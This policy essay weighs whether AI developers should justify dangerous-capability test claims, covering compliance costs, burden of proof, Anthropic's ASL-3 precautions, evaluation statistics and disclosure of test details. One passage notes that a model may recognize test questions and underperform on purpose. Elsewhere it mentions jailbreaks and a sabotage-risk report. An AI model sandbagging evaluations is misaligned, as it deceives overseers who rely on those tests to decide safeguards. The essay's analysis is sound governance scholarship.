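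The GDPR affects more than 20 million firms, while the chairs of the EU Code expected the Code's safety duties to apply to only a handful of providers. A developer whose model is large enough to be covered also has to pay to train it, so revenue can be a misleading guide to what the developer can afford.

As a rough estimate, if a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training a model with 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, would take about 6.9 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. SB 53, the frontier AI law California passed in 2025, applies above 10^26 operations, which would cost about $140 million. A $1 million validity argument would add about 7% to the training bill at the EU's threshold and 0.7% at California's. Including salaries, experiments and failed runs in the bill would make both shares smaller.

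At California's threshold, the price of computing keeps out far more small firms than a validity argument would. The objection is stronger at the EU's threshold. A model near it might need separate arguments about biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and five such arguments at $1 million each would add about 36% to the cost of the training run. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will be able to reach a fixed threshold. If the EU rules eventually cover hundreds of models, as the Code's chairs warned they might, AI developers will look more like the firms in the GDPR studies.

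### Exemptions and help for small developers

Lawmakers can respond by making the rules lighter for small firms, as they often have in the United States. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They have to publish a framework that covers how they assess capability thresholds, and summarize their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish basic information about their models and report critical safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also has a revenue limit.

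A revenue limit like this answers most of the fixed-cost objection. If only developers with at least $500 million in revenue had to write validity arguments, a $1 million argument would cost each at most 0.2% of its revenue. Developers just above the limit would bear the heaviest burden, much as mid-sized firms do in the US data.

The EU puts less weight on company size. A small company whose model counts as having systemic risk has the same basic duties as a large one. However, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), small and medium-sized enterprises and "small midcaps", the next size up, may ask the AI Office for help with monitoring a model after its release. This may be useful, but it wouldn't pay for a laboratory study before release.

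Exempting small developers is a problem because a small developer can have a capable model. A new company might raise a billion dollars from investors, train a model that can help a novice make a dangerous virus, and release it for free before it has any revenue. If the company wrongly claims that its model is below the threshold, its small size does not reduce the harm. A revenue limit would exempt this company from writing a validity argument, while a large developer with a weaker model would have to write one.

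The case for size exemptions is stronger in privacy law, because company size is a much better guide to how sensitive a firm's data is than to what an AI model can do. Demirer told MIT Sloan that policymakers may want to exempt firms from privacy rules based on their size. A small manufacturer usually holds less sensitive data than a national telecoms company, so exempting it gives up relatively little protection.

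A better rule would require a validity argument or the stronger safeguards from any developer whose model came close to a capability threshold, and small developers could get public money or free access to a laboratory. Revenue is a reasonable basis for deciding who pays for the work, but not whether a dangerous model needs it. The public would bear some of the cost, and the regulator would need a cheap way to tell which models were close to a threshold, such as the first tier of testing that Vanschoren proposes.

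### Who designs the tests

Large developers could also gain an advantage by influencing which tests regulators use. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, point out that the companies that make and sell AI also do much to design and promote its evaluations. The same evaluation can serve as marketing, a proposed governance tool, and evidence for or against regulation.

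Abdu and Jacobs compare evaluations with technical standards, which organizations such as the International Organization for Standardization develop through voting rules and balanced representation. In other industries, experts usually agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether products meet it. In AI, companies often release an evaluation without an agreed standard, and policymakers then treat the evaluation as if it were one. Because new benchmarks appear constantly and there is little agreement about which to use, a company can choose the ones that suit it.

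Agreed standards can still favor large firms. Abdu and Jacobs note that powerful companies may push for complex standards to make entry harder for competitors, or influence the research behind a standard through funding and committee seats. A large AI developer might similarly persuade a regulator to adopt a test that needs expensive equipment it already owns. Abdu and Jacobs make a conceptual argument, though, and have no data on whether any AI company has gained an advantage this way.

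Requiring a public rationale for each test could strengthen this influence. A large developer can hire measurement specialists to write a long, persuasive case for its own test, and a regulator with few staff may adopt the test because it has the best documentation. Abdu and Jacobs warn that making evaluations more like standards would add to their authority without resolving the political choices in them, such as which harms count, and a polished validity argument could have the same effect.

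But a company can more easily choose a convenient test when it doesn't have to explain its choice. Suppose a large developer proposes the 100 written questions from the virus example as the common test. It would have to explain in its rationale why a model that does badly on the questions can't give a novice substantial help. A university laboratory could then look for a model that scores 35 and still helps novices, and a small developer could object that the cut-off of 50 is just above the large developer's own score. Without a written rationale, both could still object to the test, but they would first have to guess what the large developer thought it showed.

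Whether a test's published rationale limits a company's influence depends mostly on who judges it. If the company that designed the test also judges the rationale, publishing it will probably do little except make the test look more respectable. Abdu and Jacobs want evaluations to rest on "careful, reasoned, and tested operationalization of concepts", meaning that people justify and check how they turn an idea such as safety into something measurable. They would involve AI experts, experts in the relevant harms, and people affected by AI systems. If such a group could reject a test, and outsiders had enough access to models to challenge it, a public rationale would be more likely to limit large companies' influence than to increase it.

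### Sharing one argument

A public rationale could also save small developers money, because they could reuse it. As with a shared argument for cheap first-tier tests, the reasoning about the test would be nearly the same for everyone, so each developer would only have to add what concerns its own model, such as elicitation.

Suppose $800,000 of the $1 million spent on a validity argument goes to the part about the test and $200,000 to the part about the model. If ten developers split the first part equally, each pays $80,000 + $200,000 = $280,000. The developer with $20 million in revenue would then spend 1.4% of it instead of 5%. If developers paid for the shared part in proportion to revenue, or a public body paid for it, the small developer would spend about 1% of its revenue.

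The saving depends on how much of the argument carries over to a new model. A study might find that written scores tracked practical help in five general-purpose models, but a sixth model trained mainly on laboratory protocols might be much more useful than a general-purpose model with the same score. Its developer would need new evidence linking written answers to practical help, which is likely to be the most expensive part of the argument.

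Sharing an argument also makes it more important who writes it. If the largest developer does, its rivals save money but depend on its test and on any assumptions that favor its own models. An independent expert group like the one Vanschoren proposes would be a safer author, provided a small developer could submit its own argument when the common one fitted its model badly.

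## Whether the requirement delays precautionary action

Gathering the evidence for a validity argument can take months, and critics worry that this will delay safeguards and that people will be harmed in the meantime. Suppose a virologist spends an afternoon with the model from the virus example and concludes that it could help a novice. If the developer has to finish a validity argument before it tightens access, and the argument needs a laboratory study, the model could be on the market for half a year with only ordinary safeguards.

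Precaution is delayed in this example because the developer has to show that the model is above the threshold before the stronger safeguards apply, so the public bears the risk while the study runs. If the developer instead had to show that the model is below the threshold, the study would take just as long, but the stronger safeguards would apply in the meantime, and the wait would burden the developer and its users.

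A law that required a validity argument for every threshold claim would be a mistake, because a developer would have to prove a suspicion before acting on it. Barnett and Thiergart avoid this problem by placing the burden of proof on the developer that wants to proceed.

### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic faced an uncertain case in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Models above the threshold needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. All of Anthropic's earlier models had run under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards.

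Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) let the company keep a model on ASL-2 only if it showed that the model was far enough below the Capability Threshold. The company had to make a compelling case that it had identified the most likely and most serious ways the model could cause harm, and its tests had to give strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get useful enough help from the model, even without its safety training, and forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. Otherwise, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". These requirements come close to a validity argument, and they applied only to the claim that a model was below the threshold.

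According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 clearly outperformed the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks for these weapons. Some outside testers also reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with them and continued to evaluate it. It judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model tested in the same period, was not near the threshold.

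Anthropic also observed that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. If safeguards required proof of danger, they would probably be delayed longest for the models nearest the threshold.

The ASL-3 safeguards included classifiers, separate AI models that check conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of content about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's protections) and used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

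After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to apply stronger safeguards to its next most advanced model whether or not it had established that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before they were needed and expected to refine them in use. A developer that started building safeguards only after failing to show that a model didn't need them would have to delay the release or rely on interim measures, which Anthropic's policy allowed if they gave the same level of assurance. Critics are right that precautions can come too late, but in this case the safeguards depended on an early start, and the burden of proof did not delay them.

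The case is weaker evidence about what a mandate would do. Anthropic wrote the policy, ran the tests and judged the results itself, and a less cautious company could have claimed from the same scores that its model was below the threshold. It is also unclear whether Anthropic would have done the same without the rule. In its announcement, it described the higher standard as a requirement for models it had not yet found to be far enough below a threshold, but also said that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution".

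OpenAI has also acted before settling a model's status. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, making it the first model it had launched at that level. If OpenAI had first needed a finished argument for the higher rating, it would have had to delay the launch or release the model under a lower rating.

### Uncertain cases under Anthropic's current policy

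Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, no longer includes the "act as though" rule. For models that can significantly help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, the company plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. But the policy no longer specifies in advance what happens when Anthropic can't tell whether a model has reached a threshold.

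The new policy gives more weight to arguments about the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that, for instance, individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its models or stealing their weights. This is closer to a safety case than to a validity argument. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow these recommendations unilaterally. In some situations, however, it promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument, such as when it has a model capable of automating AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In other cases it remains free to take precautions, and says it would strongly consider a pause.

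Anthropic justifies the change by pointing to competition. It argues that if one developer paused development to add safeguards while less careful developers carried on, the world could end up less safe. This is a reason to doubt that voluntary rules about uncertain cases will last, but it is a weaker argument against a legal rule, because a law could bind the competitors too.

In at least one uncertain case, Anthropic used a written argument as the precaution. Its earlier policy required a written argument about the risks of models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, but only once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would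 like. So it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had committed to do for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

### How many failures rule out a rare success

How long a developer needs to support a below-threshold claim depends partly on how many tests it has to run. Suppose a capability threshold is a 1% success rate on some proxy task, and the model fails at every attempt. If its true success rate is r, the probability of no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

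r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

Ten failures in a row would be unsurprising even for a model that succeeds one time in five. To put the success rate below 1%, the developer needs 299 consecutive failures. If it plans a test that allows one success, it needs 473 attempts.

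A model that is below the threshold can still fail the test. A model with a true success rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only about a 22% chance of getting through 299 attempts without a success. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 74%. A developer whose model is close to the threshold would need a much larger test, which fits Anthropic's experience that such models take longer to assess.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, finds that several widely cited negative results had too little statistical power for the policy claims that accompanied them. It suggests saving time with sequential tests, in which the evaluator checks results as they come in and stops once they are clear enough. When the capability is absent, a sequential test takes up to 40% fewer trials on average for the same guarantees.

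Where software can run and mark the attempts, even a few thousand may not take long, so sample size alone is unlikely to hold up safeguards for months. The bound also proves much less about real-world harm than it seems to:

- The formula assumes independent attempts. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks make 300 attempts, but if the model always fails the same tasks for the same reasons, the evidence is closer to that from 30 attempts, and the bound is 9.5%.
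- A low success rate may be enough for someone who can keep trying. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about 63%.
- The model may be dangerous without completing the task itself, for instance if it helps a person past the step where most novices give up.
- The bound applies only to the proxy task and the elicitation that the testers used.

The last two problems usually take longest to resolve, because resolving them means studying what people can do with the model.

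### A trial that took nine months to reach the public

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025. They worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including the Claude Opus 4 series, without safety classifiers.

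The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks. Its largest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (P = 0.059).

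Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People in the AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

These results are weak evidence that the models gave little help. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and far fewer did. They estimate that with so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a rough calculation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had.

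Hong and colleagues published the results on February 18, 2026, about nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4 and almost six months after the last laboratory session. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6. A regulator could have asked for the data sooner, but would still have had to wait for recruitment and eight weeks of laboratory work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of worst-case risk, partly because newer models specialized in biology make fewer errors and partly because novices may get better at using AI.

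If a rule had required proof that Opus 4 was above the threshold before ASL-3 safeguards applied, the model would have run under the weaker safeguards for nine months, and this trial would not have changed that. If the rule had instead required proof that Opus 4 was below the threshold, the model would have had the stronger safeguards for those nine months, and the trial would probably not have justified removing them. The trial's interval runs from a slight disadvantage to more than double the success rate, so it can't settle either claim. When even a good study is inconclusive, the rule for uncertain cases effectively determines which safeguards apply.

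### What six months of waiting costs

A developer doesn't have to settle a model's status to decide whether to act. Let C now be the monthly cost of the stronger safeguards, p the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, and H the harm that the safeguards would avert each month if it has. Adopting them now is worthwhile if

pH > C

In an invented example, the safeguards cost $2 million a month and would avert $100 million of harm a month if the model were above the threshold. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that it is. The expected benefit is then $10 million a month, five times the cost. If the developer waits six months for a study, the expected net loss is

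6 × ($10 million − $2 million) = $48 million

This is an average of two outcomes. Waiting saves $12 million if the model is below the threshold and costs $588 million if it is above. Waiting therefore makes sense only if the developer thinks there is less than a 2% chance that the model is above the threshold.

The study's value doesn't change this result, because the developer can run the study with the safeguards in place and remove them if the model turns out to be harmless. Waiting makes more sense when part of the cost is impossible to recover. Suppose the developer would also have to spend a one-off K to build the safeguards, and the study will reveal the truth after six months. By waiting, it avoids spending K in the 90% of cases where the model is below the threshold. Acting now is then better only if

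$48 million > 0.9K

so K must be less than about $53 million. A developer that has already built the safeguards, as Anthropic had for Opus 4, doesn't face this cost. One that expects to need them for its next model anyway loses little by building them early.

Critics of precaution can object to the use of p and H. Nobody has good data on either, and with a large enough H, even a tiny p justifies almost any safeguard. This is a serious problem for the formula, but a developer that waits is also implicitly making a judgment about p and H.

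### The dispute over evidence-based policy

A similar disagreement exists about AI regulation in general. Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard leads regulators to neglect some risks and can make it harder to get the evidence they need.

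They argue in part that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and a disaster that has never happened leaves no data. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. The formula for zero successes also applies to zero accidents. Even if each launch had carried the same independent risk, nine safe launches would show only that the accident rate was below about 28%.

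Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. In those cases, someone had to show that a product was dangerous before anyone acted. A company that has to justify its below-threshold claims must show that its product lacks a dangerous ability, so missing evidence would no longer help it avoid restrictions.

The duty would also change companies' incentive to investigate. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that companies should not put dangers in writing, because the documents can be used against them in court. If stronger safeguards apply only after someone has demonstrated the danger, a developer can avoid them by not looking very hard. Applying the safeguards until the developer has shown that its model is below the threshold would give it a reason to test.

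Bommasani and his colleagues have since moved closer to this view, or at least emphasized it more. In 2025 he and 19 others published an article in *Science* on how policy can speed up the production of evidence. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani says the aim is to avoid "being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence" and acknowledges that people have used the demand for evidence to obstruct regulation. He wants companies to disclose more about how they reduce risks, and policymakers to encourage outside testing before release. Casper and colleagues also want outside risk assessments, along with several kinds of mandatory documentation. The two groups therefore agree on much about how to get evidence, but they probably still differ on how much of it regulators need before restricting developers.

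Casper and colleagues distinguish process regulation, which covers how developers work, from substantive regulation, which limits what they may do with their systems. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence and are usually much less burdensome.

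If a developer only has to write down its reasons, a requirement for validity arguments is a process rule, and supporters can fairly reply that a little extra paperwork does small harm. If stronger safeguards apply whenever the reasons are inadequate, the rule also has a substantive part, and a critic can use Casper and colleagues' own distinction to argue for postponing that part. A supporter can answer that the developer can remove the restriction by producing evidence, and usually has better access to the model and its test results than anyone else. This answer is reasonable where the evidence is obtainable, but the novice trial shows that such evidence sometimes can't be obtained.

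### Safeguards first, and what they cost

Supporters of validity arguments can answer the objection about delay by requiring an argument only when a developer wants to avoid or remove the stronger safeguards. The developer could then adopt those safeguards at any time without justifying them. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 and said it might remove them if it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

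Precautionary action will put needless restrictions on some harmless models. Anthropic accepted that its classifiers would add a "moderate" amount of computing and would sometimes block legitimate requests, though it expected the blocking to affect only a narrow range of traffic. It let vetted organizations apply for exemptions from some of the blocking, but a biologist whose employer hasn't been vetted may still lose useful help. That loss belongs in C along with the developer's own costs.

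In the invented example, nine out of ten such models would be below the threshold. Six months of safeguards for those nine would cost 9 × $12 million = $108 million and prevent no harm, while safeguards on the tenth would bring a net benefit of $588 million, so the policy would be worth its cost. Acting early is much easier to defend when the safeguards are narrow, because if the developer blocked most questions about biology and the cost per model rose to $12 million a month, it would exceed the expected benefit of $10 million a month.

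The restrictions may also last much longer than six months. A developer may never get strong enough evidence to remove them, and later models will usually be more capable. More than a year after Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, its policy was to maintain or strengthen them. A regulator that requires "temporary" safeguards should therefore ask whether they would be worth keeping for years.

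When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who has them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The precaution would therefore have to be withholding the weights, which may mean giving up the planned release, a much bigger sacrifice than running a classifier. Releasing a dangerous model is also much worse, because nobody can recall the weights once other people have copied them. Since both errors are more serious, getting the evidence before release matters more than it does for a model that a company runs on its own servers.

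Besides limiting the rule to models that score near a threshold on cheap initial tests, a regulator could set itself a deadline for reviewing requests to remove safeguards, so that a harmless model doesn't stay restricted because of a backlog. It could also ask for less evidence when a developer wants to remove only some safeguards, for example to give a university laboratory access. The evidence would then only have to support a claim about those users.

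A developer that adopts safeguards early still has to claim that its model is below the next threshold. When Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, it also had to determine that the model didn't need the stricter ASL-4 standard. It expected the relevant ASL-4 threshold to be the ability to substantially help state weapons programs, but it had not yet specified the ASL-4 safeguards. If a developer can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold whose safeguards are still unspecified, it has none ready to adopt, and the cautious choice may be to hold the model back.

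## Whether written arguments expose hazardous test details

A test for a dangerous ability can itself contain dangerous information, so a developer that has to explain its test in writing might reveal something it should keep secret. This objection covers two harms. The first is an information hazard, where the document helps a reader cause damage. The second is test exposure, where the questions become known, models or developers can train on them, and later scores mean less. Exposure can happen even when every question is harmless. Test writers can remedy exposure by replacing the known questions, but nobody can recall a dangerous instruction once people have copied it.

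Either harm counts against the requirement only if three premises hold:

1. A convincing validity argument has to describe the test in detail.
2. That description has to be public.
3. Publishing it adds to the danger.

### How much detail an argument needs

The developer in the virus example could publish the number of questions, the score and the confidence interval without revealing any questions, and a reader could tell from these that 100 questions were too few. Scoring is harder to check this way, because a reader who suspects that the answer key is too strict has to see the question and the key.

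*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, and one of its model passages shows how much a developer can explain safely. In it, an invented developer commits in advance to treating a score below 60%, the level of a human novice, as strong evidence that its model lacks expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. The developer reasons that multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. It also admits that about 30% of the questions cover techniques that most attackers probably wouldn't use. Nothing in the passage would help anyone make a weapon, but readers have to trust the developer's description of the questions.

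The third premise is weak for questions like those in the virus example, which concern harmless procedures and add little to what a laboratory manual contains. But the reasoning can be more sensitive than the questions. To justify the extrapolation step, the developer has to explain which obstacles stop most novices and why a novice with the model couldn't get around them. An attacker might learn the easiest route from a frank explanation, or notice one that few people had considered. Barnett and Thiergart exempt such cases from publication. The critics are therefore right about the extrapolation step, which is unfortunately the part of the argument that most needs checking.

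The second premise is the easiest to reject, because a developer can write an argument without publishing it. But an argument is less useful if only a few people may read it, so who may see which parts matters a great deal.

### What happens when questions leak

A model trained on a test's answers looks more capable than it is. If the test is for a dangerous ability, this leads to unnecessary safeguards, which is usually the less serious error. A model can also look less capable than it is, if its developer trains it to fail the known questions while leaving the underlying ability intact, or if it recognizes the questions and underperforms on purpose. A developer that wrote its own test already knows the questions and can train its model to fail them even if they are never published. Exposure therefore does the most damage when an outside body wrote the test and several developers use it.

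The damage also depends on how many questions become public. If the developer in the virus example publishes one of its 100 questions and every later model memorizes the answer, scores rise by at most one point. If it instead publishes five randomly chosen questions with each of ten model reports, the expected number of public questions is

100 × (1 − 0.95^10) ≈ 40

and the test is close to useless. Publishing the same sample question every time avoids this.

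### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The resulting standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** the ability and threat that the test concerns, the scores that would count as strong evidence either way, and a sample question with an answer.
- **Construction and scoring:** the number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, and how people or models graded the answers.
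- **Elicitation:** the version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, and the prompts, tools and computing limits.
- **Performance:** suitable summary scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Baselines:** how people did on the test and what qualifications they had, or another comparison if human results weren't feasible.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion and its connection to the evidence, the results that would have changed it, and any notable disagreement about it.

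Much of this would belong in a validity argument. But STREAM grades only the reporting, so a report can meet every criterion even if the test is poor or the conclusion is wrong, as long as it gives outsiders the information to see that.

McCaslin and colleagues removed or changed criteria that experts flagged as potentially sensitive. They let a developer black out major parts of the sample question if a reader can still tell how complex the task is. Their example hides the pathogen and the procedure but shows the question's structure, the length of the hidden passages and how hard the question is compared with the rest of the test.

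A developer can also leave a sensitive detail out altogether without losing credit. To do so, it must give the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and confirm in its report that it has done so. The independent party then provides a statement about what it saw. Developers can do the same with details of how testers got around a model's safeguards, which could be more useful to an attacker than the test questions.

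Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), three of STREAM's creators, applied the standard in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. They found that none of the reports gave a sample question, full details of elicitation, or specific results that would have changed its conclusion. Security may explain some of the first two omissions, but it is a poor explanation for the third, and it does not explain why Google DeepMind's report left out the scores of human experts.

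Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that readers couldn't tell whether it tested factual recall or reasoning and planning. Anthropic could have made this clear by publishing a heavily redacted question, as OpenAI had already done for an earlier biology test. Three reports are a small sample, and applying the criteria takes judgment, but the reports suggest that developers leave out much that they could safely disclose.

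### Redaction rules in the EU and California

A signatory of the EU Code may redact from its report to the AI Office only what national security law requires, according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's page. If the AI Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory may send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The public gets only a summary, with high-level descriptions of the signatory's results and safeguards, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The signatory may remove anything from the summary that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

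California's SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it must publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The EU and California rules would both let a developer withhold hazardous parts of a validity argument from the public. The EU regulator automatically gets to read the withheld parts, while the public is more likely to learn that something is missing under California's rules. A rule for validity arguments could easily require developers to give the regulator the full argument and tell the public when parts have been withheld.

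The exceptions for commercial secrets are easier to abuse than those for safety. Elicitation methods can be commercially valuable, so a developer that spent only one afternoon on elicitation could withhold all details of it as a trade secret. Publishing the number of hours spent would greatly help readers judge the strength of a below-threshold claim while revealing very little to competitors.

### New York's truth-in-testing law

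Makers of university entrance exams faced a similar demand in 1979, when New York passed a law requiring them to disclose questions and answers. In *Truth-in-Test Law Bodes and Ill Wind for SATs, ACTs*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader says the Educational Testing Service, the largest test company, lobbied heavily against the bill. Nader supported the law, so his account is partisan. That September, The Harvard Crimson reported that one test company was worried about how many students the law covered and the cost of copying "millions of pieces of paper".

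The law took effect in January 1980. Students in Florida and New York then found errors in their exams, and about 269,000 students across the country eventually received higher scores, as Education Week (1981) reported. In March 1981 the College Board, which sponsors the SAT, made disclosure its policy nationwide. It evidently thought it could manage any security risk for its main exam.

Disclosure caused more trouble for tests with few takers, because the cost of replacing disclosed questions falls on fewer people. The College Board at one point planned to drop nine low-volume achievement tests, including Hebrew and physics, according to JTA's *New York State Law to Benefit College Bound Jewish Students*. When it went to court over the law in 1990, it argued that disclosure had made some special tests, including one for Spanish-speaking students, too expensive to offer in New York, and that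 keeping some tests confidential would allow more test dates. Supporters of the law accused the test makers of contempt for public accountability (Education Week, 1990). The College Board had an obvious interest in stressing these costs.

Test makers also objected to disclosure on copyright grounds. In January 1990 a federal judge barred New York from enforcing the disclosure rule against the Association of American Medical Colleges, but it was unclear at the time whether the ruling would help other test makers, according to Walsh (1990).

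The law now addresses some of these problems. Under the New York State Senate's text, a test agency may withhold exams given to no more than 5% of a program's expected test takers or 5,000 people a year, whichever is less. The College Board must disclose four SAT exams if it holds seven or more regular sessions in a year, according to the text published by LegalFix. It can therefore keep some questions for later use.

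New York has also required evidence that doesn't reveal any questions. The 2013 version of the law on Justia required test agencies to report "differential item functioning", which shows whether people of similar ability from different groups do equally well on the same question, and to document how they calculated it.

This history is good evidence that a large testing program can survive the disclosure of its questions if it can afford new ones. AI tests are more like the low-volume exams, because experts have to write the questions and only a few developers use the tests. If each question in the virus example cost $500 to write and check, replacing all 100 would cost $50,000. The developer would also have to show that the new questions tracked practical help as well as the old ones did, which could cost far more. The New York law doesn't provide evidence about information hazards, because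 a published algebra question doesn't help anyone cause harm.

### A union's demand for an employer's test

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979) concerned how much a union needed to see to challenge a test. Detroit Edison, an electricity company, used an aptitude test to select workers to maintain the instruments in its power plants. In 1971, ten employees at one plant applied for six openings. None reached the cut-off score of 10.3, and the company eventually filled the jobs with people from outside their bargaining unit. The employees' union complained that the test was unfair and took the case to arbitration.

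The company gave the union its validation studies, which compared workers' test scores with their supervisors' ratings. It later added details of the scoring and the applicants' scores with the names removed. It also supplied about 146 sample questions similar to the real ones, according to the transcript of the oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Detroit Edison Company v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978). But it refused to provide the test itself or the answer sheets. It offered instead to show them to a psychologist of the union's choice, and the union refused.

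The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labor law, ordered the company to give the test directly to the union, which had to keep it secret. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that this condition did not protect the test well enough. The majority accepted that the test would lose its validity if future applicants saw it, and thought the most realistic danger was an accidental leak. When the case went back to the Sixth Circuit, that court refused to enforce direct delivery (*National Labor Relations Board v. Detroit Edison Company*).

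The arbitrator had reached a decision without seeing the test. He found it a valid predictor of job performance, but concluded from the company's statistics that the cut-off was too high because it excluded some people who would probably have succeeded. He told the company to reconsider three applicants who had scored between 9.3 and 10.3, and it promoted one of them. This is a strong counterexample to the first premise, at least for the decision step, because it shows that a critic can prove a cut-off wrong without seeing the questions.

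The validation studies made this possible. The developer in the virus example has no comparable study linking its written questions to practical help, so keeping the questions secret would leave critics with much less to examine. Detroit Edison's lawyer agreed at oral argument that a "very suspect" test should go to a psychologist of the union's choice. A regulator could likewise let reviewers see more of a test when the evidence for its validity is weak.

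The dissenting justices on the U.S. Supreme Court saw a problem with using experts as intermediaries. Justice White wrote that the expense of hiring a psychologist might discourage the union from asking for the material at all. A small university group that wanted to challenge an AI developer's test would have the same difficulty, so public money for reviewers would help.

### Cleared reviewers and everyone else

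The standard reply to the disclosure objection is to publish a summary and give full details only to a few reviewers whom the developer or the regulator trusts with sensitive information. This deals with most of the information hazard, but it excludes outside readers who might notice a bad argument. For example, students found the errors in the 1980s entrance exams, and no test company would have chosen those students as reviewers.

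In an invented example, three cleared reviewers each have a 30% chance of noticing a particular flaw, while 200 outside readers each have only a 1% chance. If these chances are independent, the probability that somebody notices is

1 − 0.7³ × 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If the outsiders see only a summary, and this cuts each one's chance of noticing to 0.1%, the probability that somebody notices falls to about 72%. Nobody knows the real figures. Readers with similar training also tend to miss the same things, so if all three reviewers came from the same institute, their combined chance would be lower than the formula gives, and losing the outsiders would matter more.

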